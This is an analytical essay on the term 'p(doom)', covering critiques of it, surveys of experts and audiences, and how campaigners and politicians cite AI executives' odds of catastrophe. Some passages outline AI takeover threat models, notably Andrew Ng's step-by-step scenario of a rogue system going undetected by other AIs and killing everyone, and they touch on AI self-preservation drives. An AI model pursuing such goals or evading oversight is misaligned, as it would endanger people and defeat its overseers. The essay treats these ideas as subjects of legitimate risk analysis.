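Some of the strongest complaints about the term "p(doom)" come from people who want to slow AI down. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that anyone trying to reduce the risk should stop using it completely. He calls his argument "complete speculation", somewhat informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

He first points out that "doom" is ambiguous. People who mean different things by it also need to settle different questions, such as whether language models can ever lead to human-level AI, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align. A reader of his post invented a conversation that shows how this ambiguity can make people misjudge each other's views. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, because she thinks humanity will very probably lose control of its future to AI. Bob also thinks this is very likely, but he takes "doom"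 to mean that everyone dies, so he says 5% and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge.

Alice and Bob make almost the same forecast but disagree about whether a future under AI control would be acceptable. That is a question about values, and a probability cannot express the answer.

The "taboo" post on LessWrong, which describes two people who share a p(doom) but expect very different futures, makes a related objection. In the forum's slang, to taboo a word is to stop using it and say exactly what you mean instead. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, regard even a comfortable future on Earth as an enormous loss because so many happy people would never exist. Someone who doesn't think those people are owed an existence might care much more about preventing a permanent tyranny. One commenter proposed splitting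 doom into four outcomes, according to whether humans die out and whether the future contains much of value, which would at least separate the forecast from the ethics.

King also thinks p(doom) is bad rhetoric. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and many feel the same about the idea of AI killing everyone, so a speaker who combines them may put listeners off both. Opponents can easily dismiss the figure as made up. He says campaigners persuaded the world to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without centring their arguments on probabilities. He would rather people first got used to such numbers in harmless settings, such as telling a friend there's a 60% chance you'll come to their party.

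When King posted the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter recalled that people used to argue for work on existential risk by multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future lives. The commenter said that many listeners dismissed this as mathematical blackmail, and that the case became far more persuasive when its supporters began to say the probability wasn't tiny. Someone replied that "bad things are likely" would still reach the average person better than "bad things are 50% likely". Another commenter thought the Doomsday Clock had worked because everybody understood it as a plea to politicians to change course, not a real probability.

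An experiment could settle part of this by giving listeners the same warning, with a percentage for a randomly chosen group and without one for the rest. King's only evidence is his experience on Twitter, where the people who argue back are probably the hardest to persuade.

His last complaint is that p(doom) has become a shibboleth, a word that shows which group its user belongs to. Members celebrate when somebody powerful says it, and some give a high number to show that they belong. He recalls a joke on Twitter that people whose p(doom) was too low could now be turned away from the effective altruists' cuddle pile. Opponents can lump everyone who worries about AI as "doomers" and dismiss them all as soon as one of them argues badly.

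One reader answered that believing AI may well kill everyone sets a person apart far more than the term does. King replied that people react to familiar phrases more than to ideas. Some people who donate to effective charities refuse to call themselves effective altruists, and he hopes that people can likewise worry about AI without joining a tribe. Dropping the term would probably help a little. The belief would be just as startling, but a newcomer could express some concern without having to pick a number that places them in a camp.

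In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky compares the social role of p(doom) to that of an astrological sign. A commenter there says that people with high numbers often recommend ignoring anyone with a low number, and vice versa. If they follow this advice, each side hears only from people who already agree with it.

### A "dumb meme", and Shapira's reply

In 2026 another LessWrong post called p(doom) a dumb meme. Its writer admits to being unable to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well. The post repeats some of King's points about ambiguity, with the example of people who give their p(doom) as roughly zero even though they expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity and keep the rest, about 80,000 people, alive for science.

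The post also objects that a p(doom) hides what a person has learned. Its example is Gloomer, who is pessimistic by temperament and starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then learns of a promising alignment technique, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. His p(doom) has only gone from 99% to 90%, so anyone who asks for it will take him for a doomer with nothing hopeful to say. But his odds have fallen by a factor of 11, which means he has seen evidence that he considers eleven times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. A listener would learn much more by asking what changed his mind.

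One objection is that p(doom) encourages fatalism. A husband who tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years may raise that chance, since she may take it as a sign that he isn't committed. Company bosses and national leaders who predict that their rivals won't slow down have a similar effect, because the rivals take this to mean that the speaker doesn't plan to slow down either.

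A low number can also mislead. The writer has met people who say their p(doom) is low because charging ahead would obviously be extremely dangerous, so humanity will surely stop in time. They agree with the doomers about the danger, but their number makes them look like accelerationists.

Some readers didn't accept the point about fatalism. One said that his best and worst possible efforts would change the probability of doom by less than 0.01 percentage points, so he could estimate it like any other outside event. This is a good answer for most people, but not for someone like Amodei, whose company's decisions are part of what he is estimating.

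Shapira replied under the post that it made its case well. He wrote that arguing over whether the answer was 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if nearly everyone put the chance of doom between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. They either give something like 0.1%, which he considers crazy, or get stuck on whether such a probability means anything.

He thinks the question yields about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. His own figures support this. If a third of guests fall outside the range and two-thirds inside, the average information in learning which group a guest belongs to is

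−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

He also thinks guests' views on policy often follow from their P(doom). His example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. He says the debate became much clearer once Tegmark had put his P(doom) at over 90% and Ball had put his at under 0.1%.

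Shapira answers the charge that the question is useless, because a gap between 0.1% and 90% gives a host an obvious place to begin. He also partly answers the complaint that it is vague, because he can ask a guest what "doom" means. A guest who expects 80,000 survivors would still fall outside his range at first, but a competent interviewer would quickly find out why.

He doesn't address what happens when the number later appears in an episode title without the hour of talk, and he doesn't answer the point about fatalism. The Tegmark and Ball example also can't show that policy views follow from p(doom), because people have a reason to settle on a number that supports the policy they already favor, low if they oppose regulation and high if they want a ban.

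*In partial defence of p(doom)* offers a second defence of the term, as a question to ask people who work at AI companies. If they say less than 1%, the writer, who is at about 80%, concludes that they probably don't know the arguments or are "maybe dumb in some ways". Researchers can check that assumption. If they say 80%, the conversation can move on to what somebody in their job should do. The writer concedes that people may become unwilling to hold different beliefs when everyone can see which ones their friends accept.

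### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined whether experts who were less concerned were also less familiar with the arguments. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

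Despite the paper's title, Field reports no p(doom) figures from respondents. He asked how well they knew eight technical concepts, when they thought people should build AI that surpasses humans, and how far they agreed with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each respondent also read one of four short passages and then rated the statements again.

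Their answers formed two clusters. People who thought the risks were overstated tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that people could always turn them off. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. These clusters look a lot like the two camps at Levin's party.

But answers would also correlate if opinion ran smoothly from relaxed to very worried, with most experts in the middle, so the correlation doesn't prove that there are two separate groups. Many of Field's respondents don't fit either camp. 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

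Many respondents were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. According to the detailed results, 21% knew the concept at least fairly well, though the abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

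People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to think the risks were overstated. Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with low concern, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that concept well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

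A handful of people may account for much of even this modest correlation. The safety researchers' average scores on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well, and if all seven safety researchers did, they made up nearly a third of that group. They were also by far the least likely to call the risks overstated, with an average score of 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics. Field could test their influence by recalculating the correlation without them.

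These results don't justify assuming that someone with a low p(doom) hasn't heard the arguments. Among people who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% still believed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, and a job in AI safety might lead to both. Field assigned the four passages at random, which could have helped separate these explanations. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that avoided existential risk. He found no significant difference in their effects.

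People may have been defending an identity, as King would expect. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

### An audience at Harvard

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 changed people's estimates much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions.

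About 180 people attended, and 89 completed anonymous surveys both before and after. They chose one of seven probability bands for AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people chose a higher band afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

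| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all.

If p(doom) is a badge of identity, people who have stated one for years should be the most reluctant to change it, and newcomers should change theirs the most. The results fit this, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the experts had already heard Soares's arguments and taken them into account.

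Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant link with their estimates, unlike in Field's survey. Afterwards, the people who knew the subject best gave lower estimates than newcomers, the opposite of Field's pattern. The relationship between knowledge and worry can depend on who attends. This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts everyone's death, and people who know the argument well and reject it mostly don't go to such events.

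Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, though the anonymous survey made it harder for him to influence individual answers. The bigger problem is that Kestin and Soares describe no comparison group. The rise may have come from the arguments, but some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they weren't persuaded, the average rise among those who stayed would look too large. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, so the change may have faded.

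The same surveys suggest that a person's estimate is a poor guide to what they want done. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher, so at least 36% supported making it a priority while giving a lower figure. This fits Shapira's concession that the difference between 30% and 70% hardly matters, at least in an audience that already leans the same way.

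Researchers could test the badge claim directly by randomly assigning people to state their p(doom) in private, in a room full of safety researchers or in a room full of accelerationists. If the number is partly a badge, the average should differ between the groups, even though everyone has the same evidence about AI.

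## Campaigns that quote executives' odds back at them

Campaigners who want to slow or stop AI development often quote the odds of disaster given by heads of AI companies, and ask why those companies keep developing it. The tactic relies on the same reasoning as the legal concept of a statement against interest. People seldom say things that damage themselves unless they believe them, so listeners give such statements extra weight.

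The argument usually goes like this:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The head of an AI company has put the chance of disaster at, say, 20%. | He meant the disaster that the campaign is talking about. |
| He wants people to buy his product, so he wouldn't say this unless he believed it. | He gains nothing from sounding worried. |
| Nobody would let an airline or a bridge builder take such a risk with the public. | AI is enough like a plane or a bridge for the comparison to be fair. |
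| His company should therefore stop. | Stopping would lower the risk, instead of leaving the work to a less careful rival. |

Campaigners can use the same quotation to argue that AI is dangerous or that the executive who said it is behaving recklessly. The first argument relies on his expertise and needs his estimate to be roughly right, while the second needs only that he believes it. A driver who thinks there is a 20% chance that his brakes will fail is reckless to take passengers, even if the brakes turn out to be fine.

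### The plane and the bridge

The best-known comparison is with boarding a plane that may well crash. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry, used it in their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, with odds from a survey of AI researchers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) uses the executives' own odds. It claims that the makers of AI see a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance that it "wipes away our species", and asks whether readers would get on a plane at those odds. Just before this, it cites Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25%, which covers catastrophes that billions of people might survive.

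In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use bridges as a comparison. They write that engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is 10,000 to 25,000 times that.

The gap is so large that the argument is hard to refute by disputing the odds. If Amodei's lower figure were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be a hundred times what a bridge engineer allows. But the standard is so strict that even LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% is ten times the limit. Anyone who would accept a risk that small needs a looser standard than the one for bridges, and has to say which benefits of AI justify it.

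Airline passengers can also choose not to fly, whereas an executive may think humanity has no such choice because somebody else will build the technology anyway. Suppose he puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if his company keeps building, 22% if it leaves the work to less careful rivals, and 3% if a treaty stops everyone. He can keep building without contradicting himself, but he has no good excuse for opposing the treaty.

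Musk answered this way in June 2025, saying that AI was happening whether he worked on it or not and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this answer is enough. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that even if the danger is as low as Amodei believes, people should be "scrambling to find a third alternative" to never proceeding and charging ahead.

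### Musk's 20% on Fox News

On 30 June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a new advocacy group, started a six-figure television campaign in the Washington area. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two advertisements, one for each side of American politics. In the one for Fox News and Newsmax, Ted Cruz asks Musk for the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity" and Musk answers "Likely 20 percent". Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, then warns that tech workers will lose their jobs. The clips The Hill describes from the other advertisement, for MSNBC and CNN, are about jobs and contain no odds of extinction.

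Musk gave his answer on Cruz's podcast in March 2025, but accounts of his exact words differ. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* quotes him as saying "20% likely. Maybe 10%", within five to ten years. CryptoRank reports the same percentages and period. In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk says only "maybe 10%", but he then calls the glass 80 to 90% full, which makes most sense if he had just given a range of 10 to 20%.

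The advertisement kept the outcome and the higher percentage from Musk's statement, but it seems to have left out the lower percentage, his optimism and his time frame of the next five to ten years. Leaving out the time frame weakened the campaign's case, because a viewer who hears 20% with no date can imagine that the danger is centuries away.

Cruz drew a different conclusion from the same answer. He turned to the race with China and said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese".

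### Amodei's 10 to 25% on two websites

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, quotes Amodei's 2023 estimate on a web page called *Extinction from AI*. The page also quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, so this version dates from then or later. ControlAI first stresses that experts who warn of extinction literally mean that everyone on Earth could die.

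ControlAI lists two quotations about the danger under Amodei's name. In one, he says he can't see any reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, but he gives no odds. In the other, he gives 10 to 25% for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". ControlAI quotes the estimate accurately, but its position on the page suggests that these are his odds of extinction. ControlAI also leaves out what he said next, that there was a 75 to 90% chance of everything going fine.

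The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023) has separate chapters on "Will AI destroy humanity?", at 59 minutes, and "Probability of AI Catastrophe", at 98 minutes. Amodei's estimate presumably comes from the later chapter, which is followed by one on misuse. CryptoSlate's *People deserve to know this threat is coming* does not make this distinction and reports that Amodei estimates "a 10-25% chance of extinction".

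ControlAI also quotes Altman, whom it identifies as chief executive of OpenAI, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, so he had no AI company that the statement could damage. He added that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. He was ranking threats by how bad they could be, and he gave no odds.

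Elsewhere on the page, ControlAI writes that the executives have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the executives signed, calls only for similar priority, and a government can give two dangers similar priority without thinking them equally likely. On its main site, in *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, ControlAI leaves out the 10 to 25% and relies on the signatures, which is safer because the statement is actually about extinction.

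Yudkowsky and Soares quote Amodei more fully, including his remark about the 75 to 90%, which they treat as a sign of a dysfunctional engineering culture. They call the interview "recent", though it was almost two years old when their book came out in September 2025.

They are less careful in the same essay when they write that executives at many leading laboratories are on record as seeing "a substantial chance of killing every human alive". In the quotations they offer, Altman and Ilya Sutskever give no odds, and Amodei gives odds, but not of extinction. Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" does refer to extinction, and they keep its time horizon, but they omit that it dates from 2011 and assumes badly done AI. Both details are in the list of experts' statements elsewhere on the *If Anyone Builds It* site.

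### PauseAI's list as a recruiting page

PauseAI uses its *List of p(doom) values* to recruit, though academics have also used it as a source of data. The list ranks people from most to least worried and places familiar dangers among them, including one trigger pull of Russian roulette (directly below Amodei), a gunshot wound to the chest, weekly BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings) for a year, and a shark attack.

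A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills with a probability of 1/6, or about 17%. The midpoint of Amodei's range is 17.5%, so PauseAI probably ranked him by that. If it had used his lower figure, he would be below the revolver. Ten trigger pulls come between Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks. The player must spin the cylinder before each pull, since otherwise he would be dead by the sixth, and his chance of dying is

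1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

These comparisons help people who find percentages hard to grasp, but they equate every p(doom) with the reader's own chance of dying. PauseAI itself warns at the top of the page that people mean different things by doom and often give no time frame.

Only two of the 22 people on PauseAI's list, Amodei and Musk, seem to run companies that build the most advanced models, so few of the entries are admissions by AI executives. PauseAI describes Musk as the chief of Tesla, SpaceX and X but omits his AI company, which is the best reason to quote him. An earlier test version of the list began with LeCun, the least worried person on it.

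The page ends by inviting visitors to join "However high your p(doom) is", so the appeal doesn't depend on any particular figure. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is also on the list, with an estimate of about 40%. According to a note, the remaining 60% consists largely of "we can pause", so his estimate already allows for the chance that campaigns like his succeed.

### Campaigns that leave out the number

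Some campaigners cite executives' warnings without giving odds. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that the company was building "technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". His wording is vaguer than CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25%, but arguably closer to what Amodei meant, because a civilisation-scale catastrophe would endanger almost everyone. Reichstadter had left a letter with a security guard asking Amodei for a meeting. Anthropic had not publicly responded when the article appeared.

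The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar argument the following month, when he backed a call by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, to prohibit superintelligence. The Daily Beast quotes him describing a technology that, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction". Russell gives no number, so he avoids attaching Amodei's percentage to the wrong event, but readers have to guess what "significant" means. In its own announcement, the institute listed concerns that began with people losing their economic role and ended with extinction.

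Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, criticised AI companies for warning about dire threats after years of trying to block regulation. This criticism avoids the objection that less careful rivals would carry on if one company stopped, since a law would bind those rivals too.

The Future of Life Institute seems to have chosen themes other than executives' odds for a mass audience. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that the institute could spend up to $8 million, starting in five states. In the two advertisements that The National (2026) describes, the narrators talk about children growing up with friends and teachers, and about the hands that built America. No study seems to have tested whether an executive's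 own odds persuade people better than a scientist's odds or an advertisement without odds.

### Whether the admission costs anything

Executives may benefit from talking about danger, and if they do, their statements are weaker evidence of it. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house, showed rows of tombstones and included the question "Can AI be trusted?" The company presumably expected to benefit from the advertisement. Fortune (2026) suggests that Anthropic's earlier audience was always going to trust its motives, but that this approach may now be turning AI's users against it.

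Some industry figures also think such talk is harmful. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. If Sacks is right, an executive who talks about extinction is probably hurting the industry, as the campaigners assume, but he could still be helping his company by making it look more responsible than its rivals.

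Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They say that executives' motives don't affect how smart machines would behave, and that they themselves were warning Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed. They note that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects among his concerns, but not the threat to humanity's existence he had described in 2015. That omission counts against the idea that he was using fear as advertising, although he signed the statement on extinction that same month. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate.

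But if executives' motives are poor evidence about the danger, their admissions are too. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accept this. They call the figures guesses that may be nonsense, and base their case on arguments about the technology. They also suspect that some executives don't fully believe what they say about the end of the world. That doubt makes the charge of recklessness harder to prove, because the charge depends on executives meaning what they say.

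Quoting executives as authorities also makes their other views more credible. ControlAI presents Amodei, Altman and Hassabis among the experts warning the public. A reader who trusts Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe has the same reason to trust the implied 75 to 90% chance of avoiding it. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by treating his estimate as too low. They compare it to a first-time bridge contractor's promise that the chance of obstacles and surprises is at most 20%.

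The tactic may also discourage executives from speaking openly. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that being honest about the potential concerns was key to a good outcome. A Future of Life Institute indicator sheet (2025) uses leaders' remarks about extreme risks as evidence of their companies' openness, so a frank answer can earn a company credit from one campaign and be used against it by another. The sheet also notes that Altman had adopted a more optimistic tone, and by September 2026 Amodei was talking about his percentages in the past tense. Nothing shows that campaigns caused either change, but an executive who dislikes being quoted this way can easily stop giving odds.

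## Politicians and regulators who ask for, state or cite the odds

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, hosted a series of closed-door AI Insight Forums, which industry and policymakers hoped would lead to legislation (Axios, 2023). The eighth, on 6 December, was about long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios", and Schumer reportedly opened it by asking every participant for their p(doom).

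Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* attributes the report to unnamed people in the room. One participant called the experience "kind of surreal" and said people gave widely varying answers or declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up but wouldn't give his own number.

Schumer's prepared text doesn't include the question. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was not to cause panic. The four points of agreement he listed in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) include more research on alignment but no probability. Nobody seems to have published the attendees' answers.

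Schumer told reporters afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. If he based this on their numbers, he may have misread some of them. Someone who says 5% because they expect Congress to act will sound reassuring to members of Congress, even though the estimate depends on them acting.

Experts who answer in front of rivals and several senators also have reasons to give higher or lower figures than they believe. Schumer could have learned more by asking everyone to write down privately how likely they thought the same outcome was over the same period.

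### What the participants put in writing

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* names 15 participants besides Schumer, including a co-founder of Anthropic and OpenAI's head of preparedness. They had to submit their statements before the event, so these aren't the answers Schumer heard. But six of the statements show how widely the participants disagreed and how few wanted to put a percentage on record.

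Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was among the most worried. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of developing smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, but gave no number. MIRI later reported that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

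Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, warned of catastrophic risks up to and including extinction, and called further progress towards human-level AI at current levels of safety "an unacceptable risk". Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wrote that all the academic work he knew of made catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". Five months earlier he had given the ABC a figure of about 20%, which he left out of the statement. He may have done so because, as he also wrote, there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers haven't reproduced in a lab.

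Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought senators were already giving the risk of AI catastrophe too much attention. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he complained that people who predict the end of humanity often do so with "minimal or no data". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, compared such fears to the old worry that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But she also wrote that policymakers can't know which group of experts is right, so they have to deal with the potential risks anyway. She proposed an institute to watch for signs of human-level AI, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life.

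The statements also differ on whether anyone can explain how AI models reach their conclusions, a question senators could have pursued without asking for probabilities. Casado wrote that recent advances had "solved" this black box problem. Bourgon wrote that we have "no real understanding" of how the systems work, and Russell called their internal principles a mystery. Casado was wrong in 2023, and a senator would have learned more by asking him for evidence than by asking for his p(doom).

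### Andrew Ng's one in ten million

Only one of the six statements, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, includes a calculation. Ng, an AI researcher and investor, saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction, but he worked through a hypothetical example in which an AI system takes over and kills everyone within 100 years. He multiplied three estimates. The last column below replaces two of them with invented figures.

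| Step | Ng's estimate | If a rogue system is good at hiding and planning |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems don't raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| It gains the ability to kill every human | Less than 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| All three happen | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

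The probability of each step has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. If a leading system has picked such a goal despite its makers' efforts, it is probably capable and misunderstood by its makers, so the chance of catching it may be much lower than usual. With the invented figures, the result is 2,500 times higher, which would put it above LeCun's ceiling of 0.01%.

Ng supports his first estimate by saying that today's systems already know they should obey the law and avoid harm. That is decent evidence about 2023 but weak evidence about the other 99 years his estimate covers. He also converts his answer into one extinction per billion years, which assumes that every century is equally dangerous, but people who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the danger to peak in the years when someone first builds it.

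He said that the example only illustrated a method and that his assumptions were debatable. Because he published the steps, a critic can change one and see how the result changes, which is impossible with a number someone calls out in a closed room. MIRI's 90% is nine million times Ng's figure. The two figures have different conditions, and Ng's covers a single scenario, but differences in definition can't explain much of that gap.

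Ng's statement also raises a good objection to the question Schumer was about to ask. Ng cites research showing that people overweight very unlikely events, especially vivid ones. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 0.0001%, people would probably give a higher number when asked, so averaging their answers would exaggerate the danger. This is a fair warning about very small probabilities, but it doesn't show that the chance of an AI catastrophe is small.

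Though a sceptic, he wanted Congress to fund the Department of Energy and NIST, the federal standards agency, to list the steps that could lead to each kind of disaster and estimate the odds. Bengio and Russell, who were far more worried, proposed rules that didn't depend on such estimates.

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and one of the senators who organised the forum, also wanted better measurement. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he told reporters it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", but that there were many gradations in between. He hoped for a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. A p(doom) can't provide these, because it puts every outcome in one of two categories.

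### Lina Khan's 15%

In November 2023, a month before Schumer declined to give a p(doom), Lina Khan told the hosts of *Hard Fork* that hers was about 15%. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law.

Khan's figure of 15% was within the range of 10 to 25% that Amodei had given that year, but an official who gives such a number faces different questions. People can ask Amodei why he doesn't stop building the technology. Khan would have had to explain what her agency was doing about the risk, and the answer was probably very little. The FTC can challenge a merger or punish a company for deceiving its customers, but neither power is much use against a system that its own makers can't control.

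An official who names a number also gives opponents something to quote. A company under investigation could cite 15% as a sign that the regulator had already made up her mind about AI, and someone who wants stricter rules could use it to accuse her of negligence. A low number would look bad after a serious accident. Schumer avoided these risks by refusing to give a number, which was probably the sensible choice for someone trying to keep both Casado and Bourgon in the discussion.

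Khan's answer of 15% was useful because it quickly showed that a regulator didn't find extinction by AI absurd, when many people in 2023 still thought of it as a film plot. She could have achieved much the same by saying that she took the danger seriously, without giving a figure.

Khan's 15% adds little to the evidence about the danger, because she is a lawyer and presumably relied heavily on what AI researchers had told her or said in public. Wikipedia's table lists her estimate alongside those of some of these researchers, so averaging the column counts their opinions twice.

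### Ted Cruz retells Musk's answer

Politicians can quote someone else's odds without having to defend them. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had asked Musk on his podcast about killer robots annihilating humanity, and he told the story again on ABC's *The View* in September 2026. By then, according to Axios, p(doom) had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers.

International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Cruz's account of asking Musk for the odds that "AI destroys humanity". Cruz said Musk looked at him and answered "10-20%", and that his own reaction was "holy crap".

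Cruz presented Musk's estimate more fairly than the television advertisement that used the same interview, because he kept the lower end of the range. But he still left out Musk's time frame and optimism, and he broadened the threat from killer robots to AI in general, including AI that destroys humanity with an engineered virus.

The bigger change was in the conclusion Cruz drew from the number. In 2025 he had gone on from it to talk about the race with China. On *The View* he used the same answer to support his description of AI as a "catastrophic risk", and by then he was working on legislation to put guardrails around it. He hadn't necessarily contradicted himself, since a person can want both to beat China and to have safety rules. Musk's 10 to 20% doesn't favour either conclusion, so a politician can cite it for whichever one is useful at the time.

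Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, cited a poll that same week to argue for regulation. He said Americans overwhelmingly wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until there were clear safety standards. His argument didn't depend on whether Musk's odds were right, though voters may have formed their views after hearing odds like Musk's.

### Witnesses before legislators

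Legislators can also raise a famous estimate at a hearing by asking a witness whether it is too high. Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026), an AI-written summary with a warning that it may contain mistakes, describes an example from a hearing of the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Someone asked whether experts such as Hinton were exaggerating the risk of extinction. The witness said they weren't, and put the risk at probably "a lot higher than 20%".

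If the summary is accurate, the witness was most likely reacting to the top of Hinton's 10 to 20% range, and 20% became the minimum here. The outcome also changed, from extinction in the question to the end of civilisation in the answer.

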